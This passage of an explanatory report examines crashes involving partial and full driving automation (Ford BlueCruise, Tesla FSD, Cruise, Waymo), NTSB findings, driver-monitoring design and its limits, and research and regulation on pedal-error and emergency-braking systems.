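| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle 71 metres away and to the right, probably the Genesis | About 64 to 57 metres |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | No vehicle | About 51 to 19 metres |
| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle 15 metres (49 feet) away | About 13 metres |
| Last 0.2 seconds | A stationary vehicle, and a request to warn the driver | Under 7 metres |

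The software's confidence rating stayed at 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. If the driver received the warning at all, it came too late to help.

A low-resolution image from the forward camera, taken one second before impact, shows a car about 100 feet ahead and what looks like a person beside it. The software recorded no vehicle at that moment. The investigators knew what to look for in the image, so it does not prove that better software would have recognised the Elantra in time. The Genesis may also have hidden the Elantra for part of the approach. If the Genesis had not been there, the Elantra would have been in view for about five seconds, but the record is too short to show when the Genesis left the lane.

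### How much could braking have done?

The following figures are arithmetic, not findings by NTSB. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier, a car at 71.7 mph (32.1 m/s) needs about 83 metres to stop. The Ford registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle at 15 metres. If its brakes had come on fully at that instant, at 7 m/s² and with no delay, the speed at impact would have been

√(32.1² − 2·7·15) ≈ 28.6 m/s

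or about 64 mph. Full braking would have removed only about 8 mph. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it would have removed less than 3 mph.

Recognising the Elantra earlier would have made much more difference. If the software had identified it when the record begins, two seconds before impact, the same brakes with the same delay would have cut the speed to about 36 mph. The decision rule that required a confidence of 5 was only part of the problem, because by the time the software first identified the car, no decision rule could have prevented the collision.

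NTSB concluded that the warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help if the Ford had been travelling at the 45 mph limit. At that speed, the sensors would have had a clear view for nearly eight seconds instead of five, and the cruise control would have been in the speed range where Ford allows it to respond to stationary vehicles. However, if the car had still registered the Elantra only at 15 metres, it would have hit it at about 31 mph even with full braking.

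### Why Ford limited the response

Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not brake for vehicles it has never detected moving, because of the limits of the car's sensors. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but to radar a stopped car can look much like a bridge support or a sign. At long range, the car may also select the wrong object. If it brakes for an overpass at 75 mph, the driver behind may crash into it.

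The problem is partly one of base rates. Suppose a car passes 100,000 bridges and signs for every stopped vehicle in its lane, and its software mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a vehicle. The system would then brake unnecessarily about 100 times for each stopped vehicle, and drivers would soon switch it off.

Emergency braking had no such cut-off, but it required strong agreement between radar and camera. Ford told NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence at night and at high speed. So neither automatic system was likely to respond to the obstacle, for related reasons, and the driver was the only remaining protection.

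The owner's manual omitted the cut-off but said that the collision systems could detect moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's maximum speed. It warned about vehicles without tail lights at night and noted that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system. A careful reader could have understood the systems less accurately than someone who had not read the manual.

NTSB nevertheless ruled out unfamiliarity with the system as a factor in San Antonio. The driver had bought the car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and showed knowledge of BlueCruise when he spoke to Ford. This is good evidence that he could operate the system and knew he had to supervise it, but weak evidence that he knew about the cut-off, which he could have crossed every day without noticing.

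Ford's concern about false activation is a better reason to limit the cruise control than to let BlueCruise run at high speeds. Hands-free mode works up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph a driver may have both hands off the wheel while the cruise control ignores stopped cars. Ford could have limited hands-free mode to 65 mph, although this would have made it much less useful on 70 mph roads. Hands-required mode works up to 113 mph. When the 2022 Mach-E was new, rating organisations tested emergency braking against a stopped car at up to 25 mph in the United States and about 50 mph in Europe, so good results were little evidence of how well the braking would work at motorway speeds.

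### Probable causes and Ford's reply

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors. For the Philadelphia crash, it blamed the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, together with distraction and misuse of the automation. The contributing factors were her speed and Ford's failure to connect its speed-limiting system properly with BlueCruise.

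The second list does not include the car's failure to detect the Elantra, although that failure resembles the one in San Antonio. NTSB may have thought it more useful to correct speed. The car had a form of cruise control that reads speed limits, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to run 20 mph over the limit. Even that setting would have held the car to 65 mph in Philadelphia.

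NTSB made six new recommendations:

- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds that reflect what the whole system can do.
- NHTSA should require cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturer of serious crashes.
- It should require crash recorders to store data on the automation.
- It should require driver monitoring that can catch repeated short distractions and phone use.
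- Ford should improve its own monitoring in the same way.
- Ford should keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and set tighter limits on speeding.

NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said in the agency's announcement, "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology" (NTSB, 2026). But in its six recommendations, the agency did not ask Ford to remove the 65 mph cut-off or explain it to drivers.

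Ford told investigators that it had to balance missed obstacles against unnecessary braking, and that its approach to false detections was "consistent with the industry". That may well be true, since the NTSB also found no recognised guidelines for such systems and wide differences between manufacturers. But an industry norm is a poor defence if the whole industry leaves drivers with the same wrong expectation. Ford's general claim that BlueCruise is safe when drivers pay attention is stronger, because an attentive driver could probably have avoided the Honda. Its weakness is that it relies on driver attention, since some test-track drivers watched an obstacle and still hit it.

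The NTSB wanted designs that keep drivers involved, as well as better monitoring. It cited research on systems that let the driver share the steering. These systems hold the lane less precisely, so the driver can feel that the automation is imperfect and pays more attention. The NTSB also cited a survey of owners of three manufacturers' systems. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by manufacturer. Some of this difference may come from who buys each make, but it suggests that design and marketing can influence what drivers believe.

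### The Tesla precedents and the rules today

NTSB had reached similar conclusions about Tesla's Autopilot, an earlier partial automation system. Before the fatal 2016 crash at Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The driver in a 2018 crash at Mountain View, California, had been playing a game on his phone. NTSB also investigated crashes at Culver City, California, and Delray Beach, Florida. It found that the probable cause of all four crashes included driver inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot.

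These investigations led to recommendations on driver monitoring, data recording and restricting automation to suitable roads. Ford followed some of this advice by installing an interior camera and limiting hands-free mode to mapped highways, but the two BlueCruise crashes happened on permitted roads with the camera working.

The United States has no federal performance standard for partial automation as a whole. The Department of Transportation's policy on automated vehicles covers only Levels 3 to 5. NHTSA planned to propose recording requirements for partial automation but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union requires recorders to store the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems. NHTSA can still investigate defects. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016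 into Tesla crashes in which it suspected that driver assistance was in use. In March 2026, the agency escalated a separate inquiry into 3.2 million Teslas.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if partial automation was in use within the preceding 30 seconds. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. These numbers are not a valid comparison of the two systems' safety, because Tesla learned of most of its cases through data that its cars sent automatically, whereas the data Ford's cars sent did not include whether the airbags had gone off.

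### An F-150 on an exit ramp

In both BlueCruise crashes, neither the driver nor the automation acted to avoid the collision. In other crashes, it is unclear who was controlling the car's speed. In the F-150 crash of 2025, the driver alleged that the cruise control was to blame, while Ford said it had been off. No public investigation has established what happened.

The alleged mechanism is possible in principle. Adaptive cruise control slows behind another vehicle and returns to its set speed when the path ahead is clear. If a driver leaves a motorway behind a slower car without cancelling the system, it may accelerate when that car moves away, just as the road begins to curve. The sideways grip needed in a bend grows with the square of speed, so taking a ramp at 45 mph instead of 30 mph requires 2.25 times as much grip.

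If Ford is right that the system was off, the driver may have made the opposite mistake and expected the truck to control its speed when neither the driver nor the system was doing so. A system that speeds up on ramps has to be made to recognise them, whereas a clearer display would help a driver who wrongly believes the system is on. Investigators could tell which problem occurred from a record of the system's state and the pedal positions, but US rules do not require such a record for partial automation. The NTSB could not have confirmed that BlueCruise was on in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes without Ford's help.

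### A fully pressed accelerator in Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot. But NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) identifies the system as Full Self Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more extensive driver-assistance software, which also requires a driver to watch the road.

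According to the same preliminary report, the driver had engaged the system but overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, as saying that the car reached 73 mph and that the driver was still pressing the pedal after the crash.

Covering Katy, a local news outlet, describes NTSB's findings as independent corroboration of Tesla's account. NTSB is independent of Tesla, but its findings rest on data from the car, as Tesla's account probably does, so their agreement is weaker corroboration than if they had used separate kinds of evidence. The outlet also reports that the driver faces a manslaughter charge. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) notes that NHTSA is also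 investigating.

NTSB's preliminary report does not determine the cause of the crash, although Fortune (2026) took the pedal data to suggest that the software was not to blame, and The Next Web reported that NTSB had found the driver responsible. NTSB (2021) warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause of another Tesla crash, near Spring, Texas, from its early findings, and the same caution applies here. The word "overrode" alone also does not establish who was steering when the Tesla left the road, because on many cars pressing the accelerator overrides the speed control but leaves the steering assistance on.

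The pedal data also don't show why the driver pressed the accelerator. He may have lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, as his statement to police implies. He may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, in which case he would have pressed harder as the house came closer. He may also have accelerated on purpose. The Next Web reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which may reflect his opinion of the software but are weak evidence of why he pressed the pedal. All three explanations are consistent with the pedal staying down after the impact.

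### Should the car have obeyed?

A driver may have good reason to override the automation with the accelerator, such as to clear a junction, finish overtaking or escape a vehicle approaching from behind. If the automation brakes for a shadow, the accelerator may be the quickest way to cancel the braking, although most drivers in the forensic simulator study failed to do so. Drivers of partially automated cars are also the fallback, and if they cannot override the automation, they are of limited use in that role. The driver of a Mach-E can override even emergency braking with the accelerator or steering.

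None of these reasons requires driving at 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit and a house ahead. A car at 73 mph needs about 86 metres to stop, compared with 17 at 30 mph, and has almost six times the energy. As with the Airbus that kept trimming against its pilot, the software does not have to identify which mistake the driver is making. It can limit the harm from all three by not accelerating the car far above the speed limit when its sensors show no clear road ahead.

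Some designs would deal with only one of the explanations. If the car required the driver to release the accelerator and press it again, an unconscious driver could not comply, and the car would get no more power. But a frightened driver who thinks the accelerator is the brake may well pump it, which the car would register as confirmation. A speed cap is a better choice here because it does not depend on why the pedal is pressed.

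The cap would need accurate information about the road. The Ford's map in Philadelphia gave a limit of 55 mph where the posted limit was 45. The opposite error, such as a 30 mph limit assigned to a motorway, could leave a driver unable to keep up with traffic. A designer could allow a margin above the limit and use a firm cap only where camera and map agree that the street is residential. Elsewhere, the pedal could resist at the limit but let the driver push past it, similar to the soft limits of the Boeing 777.

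Drivers also press the wrong pedal in cars without any automation, so the case for a cap does not depend on Full Self Driving. Automation may strengthen that case, because a driver who has not used the pedals for several miles may be less sure where his foot is, and a car that already reads the speed limit and watches for obstacles has most of the equipment a cap needs. After the Philadelphia crash, NTSB similarly recommended that Ford use the speed-limiting system against excessive speeding. That recommendation concerns the speed a driver sets for cruise control, though, and a limit on set speed would not stop the car from speeding up when the driver presses the accelerator.

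### When nobody is driving

Without a driver, there is no mode confusion inside the car, but the software can still misread an event its designers did not anticipate. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping.

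The car then moved off because its software had classified the collision as a side impact, and its programmed response was to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired to review the crash, found that one of the car's cameras had her legs in view, but the software did not track her. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known about the collision and would not have driven on without checking.

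Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another. This manoeuvre is the fallback at Level 4, and here it caused further injuries. The software had detected a collision but lost track of what the car had hit, and it pulled the car over, which was safe only if nobody was underneath. The car could have stayed still until a remote employee checked the cameras, though this would have blocked a city street for a few minutes. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the next month and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision.

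Investigators initially had trouble getting a full account. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that didn't mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Because there was no driver to interview, investigators relied on Cruise's data even more than the NTSB had relied on Ford's.

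On 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and the child had minor injuries. The company said that its model of an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The model starts from the same initial speed, so the comparison does not show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly.

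NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. A slightly lower speed could have made a large difference, because constant braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount with each metre travelled. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to about 6 mph before reaching the child. If it had started at 16 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance, it would have stopped almost exactly where the child was.

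## Trials of systems that watch the operator

A driver's eyes, hands and feet often reveal a mistake a few seconds before the car's path does. A system that could interpret these signs might prevent a crash that it would otherwise only make less severe.

### The case for knowing the driver

In *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (2008), Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, argues that a machine needs real-time information about its operator. His example is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which waits until the driver is clearly too late. A system that could predict the delay could start braking sooner, and at 7 m/s² each extra second of braking reduces speed by about 16 mph.

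A system with no information about the driver has to use the same threshold for alert and inattentive drivers, so it will act too early for some or too late for others.

Inagaki thinks prediction is possible because drivers perceive and decide before they act, and many errors begin in those stages. He cites a 1979 American study of crash causes by Treat and colleagues, in which the team that investigated crashes in depth identified recognition errors as a definite cause in 41.4% of cases and decision errors in 28.6%.

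From 2004 to 2007, Inagaki led a government-funded project that fitted drivers and seats with sensors. Pressure sheets in the seat could distinguish a driver ready to brake from one with both feet on the floor. A driver who follows another car with both feet on the floor probably expects the cruise control to do any braking. Mental distraction was harder to detect. Some drivers' noses cool when they think hard, but tension can also cool the nose, so the researchers had to combine several measurements and tune them to each driver.

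The project's researchers also inferred drivers' intentions. Truck drivers who want to overtake look repeatedly at the side mirror, and an algorithm that used these glances could detect a planned lane change a couple of seconds before it began. Inagaki describes how a car could use this to arm its emergency brake while the driver watches the mirror for a gap. If the vehicle ahead brakes hard, the car brakes immediately, because the driver is probably not looking ahead. Otherwise the system disarms itself and the driver never notices.

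The same glances could justify braking later, since they would help a safety filter recognise a driver who is about to move into an empty lane. But they also show that the driver isn't watching the vehicle ahead, so the designer has to decide which matters more. Inagaki's choice is cautious, since arming the brake has no effect unless the vehicle ahead slows down. However, his cases are scenarios, and the paper gives no error rates for the sensors.

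### A missing action and a wrong one

A system that has inferred a mistake can warn the driver or act without the driver's consent. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) analyses this choice for two kinds of mistake: failing to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply, and doing something dangerous, such as steering into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind.

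For a missing action, let *a* be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, *b* the probability that it recognises the lack of a response, and *w* the probability that a warned driver reacts in time. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, the chance of preventing the accident is

- *a*·*b*·*w* with a warning
- *a*·*b* with automatic braking

With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, a warning prevents 66% of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%.

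For a wrong action, *b* becomes the probability that the computer detects what the driver is about to do. The computer can then apply hard protection, which temporarily ignores the driver's steering, or soft protection, which stiffens the wheel but lets the driver override it by steering harder. Hard protection again prevents *a*·*b* of the accidents. Soft protection prevents fewer, because some drivers will override it when they should not.

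Automatic action is almost certain to come out best in these formulas because they assume that it always works once triggered. The analysis of errors is more useful. A car can easily check whether the driver is braking, so it will rarely wrongly conclude that the driver has failed to act. To block a dangerous lane change, it has to infer the driver's intention early, and Inagaki and Sheridan accept that the error rate may then be significant. Waiting would improve the inference but leave less time for a warning to work.

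Errors in judging the traffic matter even more when dangerous manoeuvres are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 intended lane changes are dangerous and the computer misjudges 1% of the safe ones. Even if it catches every dangerous lane change, it will obstruct about ten safe ones for each dangerous one. Soft protection still lets those drivers change lanes, which is a strong reason to prefer it.

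In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, warnings were not effective enough when drivers disregarded them. Hard protection against a lane change prevented more accidents than warnings did, but drivers did not fully accept it. They readily accepted automatic braking after they had failed to brake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept help with something they have failed to do but resist a machine that stops them from doing what they want. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so drivers might well be less tolerant of a real one.

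The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with a system that takes over automatically. Soft protection reduces this conflict because the driver can take back control.

### How Ford's monitor works

Most driver monitoring systems measure where the driver is looking, which is simpler to measure than intention. In the Ford Mustang Mach-E, a camera on top of the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. Software assigns each gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the centre screen, a side window or the footwell. Only a gaze at the windscreen counts as attentive, and a timer runs while the driver looks anywhere else.

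| Driver's response | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Looks away for 5 seconds | Shows a warning, with a chime unless the driver is looking at the instruments |
| Keeps looking at the instruments for 3 more seconds | Adds the chime |
| Still does not look at the road | Adds a continuous sound and a vibration |
| Ignores all the warnings | Brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it cannot see the lane lines |

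The warning sequence suits a driver who has stopped looking at the road altogether. But at 75 mph the car travels about 168 metres before the first warning, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds normally restarts the timer.

In San Antonio, the last alert came 8 seconds before impact. Based on the car's speed, the Honda was then about 270 metres ahead, in plain view and three times the stopping distance away. The alert came early enough, but it failed because the driver could satisfy the monitor with a glance and then look back at the screen. His last three looks at the screen lasted between 1 and 1.6 seconds, too short for any reasonable limit on a single glance to catch.

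Ford did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or impairment. A separate feature monitors steering for signs of drowsiness, so it does not work in hands-free mode, when a drowsy driver has the least to do. In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the drunk driver looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. Congress required NHTSA to issue a rule on technology to detect impaired drivers in new cars, but the agency missed the deadline.

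### A phone on the steering wheel

The Philadelphia driver had probably been using a phone, so NTSB tested whether the monitor could classify a gaze at a phone as a gaze at the road. On 21 November 2024, its investigators put a driver in a stationary 2022 Mach-E at a Ford building in Dearborn, Michigan. They adjusted the seat and steering column until the camera's view matched the image from the crash. Ford simulated the monitor's normal operation and connected a display that showed how the software classified each gaze.

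The driver looked at markers on the windscreen, just below it, and on top of the steering wheel. He then held a phone at the top of the wheel, first horizontally and then vertically, and looked at the phone and the other markers.

| Where the driver looked | No phone | Phone held horizontally | Phone held vertically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the wheel, or the phone held there | Instruments | Windscreen | Windscreen |
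| Windscreen, left and right | Windscreen | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Below the windscreen, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Below the windscreen, left | Instruments | Alternated between the two | Instruments |

The software correctly classified every gaze at the windscreen and all but one of the gazes below it, but it misclassified both looks at the phone as looks at the road. It estimates the direction of the driver's gaze using a camera that faces the driver from the steering column. The camera can't capture an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen, so the software has no information about what blocks the driver's view.

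The test showed that a driver could look at a phone in this position indefinitely without an alert. Better eye tracking alone would not solve the problem, because the cause is the camera's location. The test used only one driver, in a parked car, and he was 3 inches taller than the driver in the crash. It does not measure how often people use phones this way or how often the monitor misses them.

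The camera's gaze estimate in the test can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees. The NTSB allowed for this by placing the markers at least 2.6 inches from the edge of the windscreen zone. On the road, the same error amounts to about 7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, or roughly two traffic lanes. A monitor can therefore correctly report a forward gaze without showing whether the driver is looking at a stopped car or at the lane beside it.

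### Stricter standards and independent ratings

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets tougher conditions for its top ratings. It requires a warning when the driver looks away for more than 3 seconds at a time, or when shorter looks away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a forward look of 2 seconds resets the count. The monitor must also detect a phone held in several positions, including high on the steering wheel.

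With a 3-second limit, the San Antonio driver would have received the last alert 2 to 5 seconds earlier, at about the moment the Honda came into view. The limit on repeated glances is less certain to have helped. If he had looked ahead for 2 seconds after that alert, the count would have restarted, and the 4 seconds he then spent looking at the screen would not have triggered a warning. The monitor's detailed record covers only the last five seconds, which isn't enough to determine whether this limit would have helped.

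The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan to Require In-Car Systems That Detect Distracted, Drowsy Drivers* reports that Japan's transport ministry plans a similar rule for new models from 2031 and existing ones from 2033. A driver would count as distracted after not looking ahead for 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h, or for 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. The systems would also have to detect sleeping drivers at 70 to 130 km/h. A UN forum adopted a new international standard for such monitors in March 2026.

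In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, and the magazine Consumer Reports have begun to rate partial automation, including its driver monitoring. The IIHS checks the accuracy of eye and head tracking, puts a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, and tests whether a weight on the steering wheel can pass for a driver's hands. Both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals, although they disagreed about some other cars. A car can rate better than its competitors and still have the faults that the NTSB found, such as accepting a 0.2-second glance as attention.

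These tests measure whether a monitor detects a staged lapse, not whether it prevents crashes. NTSB based its call for a US standard on the faults it had found, NHTSA's continuing research and the stricter test protocols, rather than on a measured reduction in crashes. The effect on crashes is hard to measure because manufacturers usually sell the camera together with hands-free steering, so comparing cars with and without the package would mix the benefit of the camera with any harm from the automation. A better comparison would use the same car and automation before and after a software update that tightened the monitor.

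### Catching a foot on the wrong pedal

A car can detect some mistakes without a camera pointed at the driver. For example, the pedal's movement and the car's surroundings may be enough to show that the driver pressed the accelerator instead of the brake.

United Nations (2024) lists Regulation No. 175 on "Acceleration Control for Pedal Error", which has been in force since 23 June 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029* describes a planned South Korean requirement at the same technical level. The device must be able to limit the car's power when three conditions hold together:

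- the car is stationary
- its sensors detect an obstacle, such as a wall or a stopped vehicle, within 1 to 1.5 metres in front or behind
- the driver suddenly accelerates

Drivers often park close to walls and often accelerate hard from a standstill, but a driver who knows what the car is about to do has almost no reason to do both at once. The combination is therefore strong evidence of an error. It doesn't show whether the driver pressed the wrong pedal or chose drive instead of reverse, but limiting the power helps in both cases. TCAS version 7.1 similarly detects when a crew is flying against its instructions, whatever the crew's reasons.

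The narrow conditions should keep false activations rare, but they also exclude many crashes. A driver who starts 10 metres from a shop window and accelerates at 4 m/s² reaches it at 20 mph, and the minimum requirement doesn't apply because the window was too far away at the start. It also doesn't cover a car that is already moving, as the Tesla in Katy presumably was when its driver floored the accelerator. Extending the rule to moving cars would require distinguishing errors from ordinary overtaking and merging, and the evidence for doing that is weaker.

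Japan proposed the UN rule because of crashes involving older drivers. According to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*, older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than younger drivers to press the wrong pedal. In British crash data, seven out of eight such errors involve cars with automatic transmission.

Japan will make the devices compulsory for automatic cars from September 2028, and for imports a year later. SoraNews24's *All cars in Japan to have systems preventing accidents* (2025) says the rule covers all automatic passenger cars made after the first date, but VOI reports that it applies to new models. A majority of recent Japanese-made vehicles already have the device, according to a Kyodo report cited by VOI, so national crash figures may change little after 2028 even if the device works well. Researchers could learn more by comparing drivers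 of the same age in the same model with and without the device.

Work on a wider global regulation was still at an early stage in March 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists documents from that month, including research questions and a proposed scenario for a driving-simulator experiment.

### Inferring a belief from behaviour

A more ambitious system would infer which belief makes the operator's behaviour sensible, which gaze monitors and pedal-error systems do not try to do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, by the computer scientists Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine, proposes that people who control a machine badly may be acting reasonably on a mistaken idea of how it responds. If so, their mistakes are evidence of what that idea is.

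Let *m* again be the operator's belief, *s* what the operator sees and *h* the operator's input. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a belief after observing an input is

P(*m* | *s*, *h*) ∝ P(*h* | *s*, *m*) · P(*m*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(*m*) is how common the belief is to begin with, and P(*h* | *s*, *m*) is how likely someone with that belief would be to act this way. A common way to model the second term is

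P(*h* | *s*, *m*) ∝ exp(*Q*ₘ(*s*, *h*))

where *Q*ₘ is how good the input would look to someone who believed *m*. People then usually choose what seems best to them, but sometimes choose something slightly worse.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that drivers are approaching a stopped car at 75 mph and one in ten wrongly expects the automation to brake. Of the drivers who know they must brake, 80% have started by the time the stopped car is 5 seconds away, and 98% by 3.5 seconds. Of those who expect the automation to brake, only 5% have started at either point. If a driver has not braked at 5 seconds, the probability that the driver holds the mistaken belief rises from 10% to 35%. If the driver still has not braked at 3.5 seconds, it rises to 84%.

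By then the estimate has little value for an emergency brake. The car needs about 90 metres to stop, so even a brake with no data on the driver would have to start 2.7 seconds before the obstacle. The confident estimate gains less than a second. It would gain more if it used earlier evidence, such as where the driver's feet were or how the driver had responded to slower traffic in the previous hour.

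Inference could help more when the operator is acting on the wrong belief than when the operator is doing nothing. Let *f*ₘ(*x*, *h*) be the result the operator expects from an input in state *x*, and *f*(*x*, *u*) the real result of a command *u*. The system could look for a command that satisfies

*f*(*x*, *u*) = *f*ₘ(*x*, *h*)

so that the machine does what the operator expected. For the Interflug and Nagoya crews, that would have meant letting a push on the column lower the nose.

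With this method, it is hard to tell an operator's beliefs from their goals. In the MD-88, for example, the turn of the vertical speed wheel was consistent with two different intentions. A system can separate beliefs from goals only with independent evidence of the goal, or by learning the operator's habits on tasks where the goal is known.

### When the estimate is wrong

A system that wrongly assesses its operator can create a mismatch that a simpler system would not. For example, if a car brakes later when it classifies the driver as attentive, a driver looking at a phone on the steering wheel may be misclassified and lose protection without knowing it.

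Designers can limit this harm by letting the estimate add protection but never remove it. The emergency brake keeps its normal threshold whatever the camera detects, while evidence of inattention can trigger an earlier warning, a longer gap to the car ahead or an armed brake, as in Inagaki's overtaking example. The San Antonio monitor's classification of the driver as attentive would then have changed nothing, and a false detection of distraction would cause an unnecessary chime. However, alert drivers would still experience unneeded braking, and preventing that was one of the reasons for monitoring drivers.

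This approach suits cars better than aircraft near the ground, where extra protection can itself be the hazard, as it was at Bilbao.

Limiting the harm of a wrong estimate doesn't answer the objection that attention is different from understanding. A stricter timer would not have helped the test-track drivers who watched an obstacle and still hit it. A good monitor can still deal with lapses like the San Antonio driver's, but designers cannot use it as evidence that the driver will be a reliable fallback.

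### How drivers adapt

Drivers also learn what they can do without triggering a warning from a monitoring system. The NTSB cites a 2025 study by Mueller and colleagues in which drivers used partial automation that required them to keep their hands on the wheel. They received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. They may have come to use the warning as a signal to touch the wheel again.

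Ford's timer could easily be used in the same way. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and glanced forward for 0.2 could spend 96% of the trip looking elsewhere without an alert. Euro NCAP's limits are much harder to satisfy, but if a 2-second forward look clears the whole count, a driver could still look away for nearly 10 seconds in every 12 or 13. Few people would do this deliberately, but drivers could gradually learn from the alerts how little they need to look at the road to avoid them.

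Designers can have the system count the driver's glances over several minutes, or withdraw hands-free mode after repeated alerts. Leaving the driver with part of the driving task may work better. The NTSB considers this stronger than monitoring alone, and cites research in which drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with a newer system than with an older one from the same manufacturer. The newer system steered for longer stretches.

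Regulators in Japan had a similar worry about AEB. They feared that drivers would stop paying attention if the car performed every safety action itself (Inagaki, 2011, *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*). Partly for this reason, designers limited early systems to reducing collision damage rather than preventing collisions.

Inagaki distinguishes overtrust, which is mistakenly judging a system trustworthy, from overreliance, which is deciding to depend on it because of that judgement. Drivers use adaptive cruise control daily, see it succeed, and gain free time by relying on it. They hardly ever see an emergency brake work, and it acts for only a few seconds, so they have no time to do anything else. He concludes that drivers are unlikely to risk their lives by depending on the emergency brake.

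This is a good argument about the seconds before a crash, but drivers can also rely on AEB over a whole journey. Someone who believes the car will brake in an emergency may feel freer to read a message on an empty road, long before the brake is needed. Researchers could test this by comparing how often the same people look away from the road in cars with and without AEB, after enough weeks for new habits to form.

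## Fleet records of automatic braking and collision avoidance

Fleet records suggest that several operator-blind systems prevent many crashes. The size of the benefit depends on what researchers compare the equipped vehicles with.

### Stability control

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. It measures the steering angle and the speed, and calculates how fast the car should be rotating about its vertical axis (the yaw rate). A common formula is

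*r* = *vδ*/(*L* + *Kv*²)

where *v* is the speed, *δ* the angle of the front wheels, *L* the distance between the axles and *K* a constant for how strongly the car resists turning at speed. A gyroscope measures the real yaw rate. With typical values (*L* of 2.7 metres, *K* of 0.0043), a car at 60 mph with its front wheels turned 2 degrees should rotate at about 9 degrees a second. If it rotates at only 4, the front tyres are sliding, and the system brakes the inside rear wheel to pull the nose into the bend. If it rotates at 15, the tail is swinging out, and the system brakes the outside front wheel.

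The system uses the steering angle as a measure of where the driver intends to go. It works whether or not the driver has noticed the ice, but if the driver panics and steers the wrong way, it helps turn the car that way.

NHTSA required stability control in a 2007 rule that took full effect with the 2012 model year. Its researchers had compared the crash records of models with and without the system. Their control group was crashes that the system could hardly affect. They estimated that stability control cut single-vehicle crashes by 34% for cars and 59% for sport utility vehicles, and rollovers by more. The system cannot increase the tires' grip, so a car that enters a bend much too fast will still leave the road.

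### Emergency braking in 98 million vehicles

PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool safety data. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched nine manufacturers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

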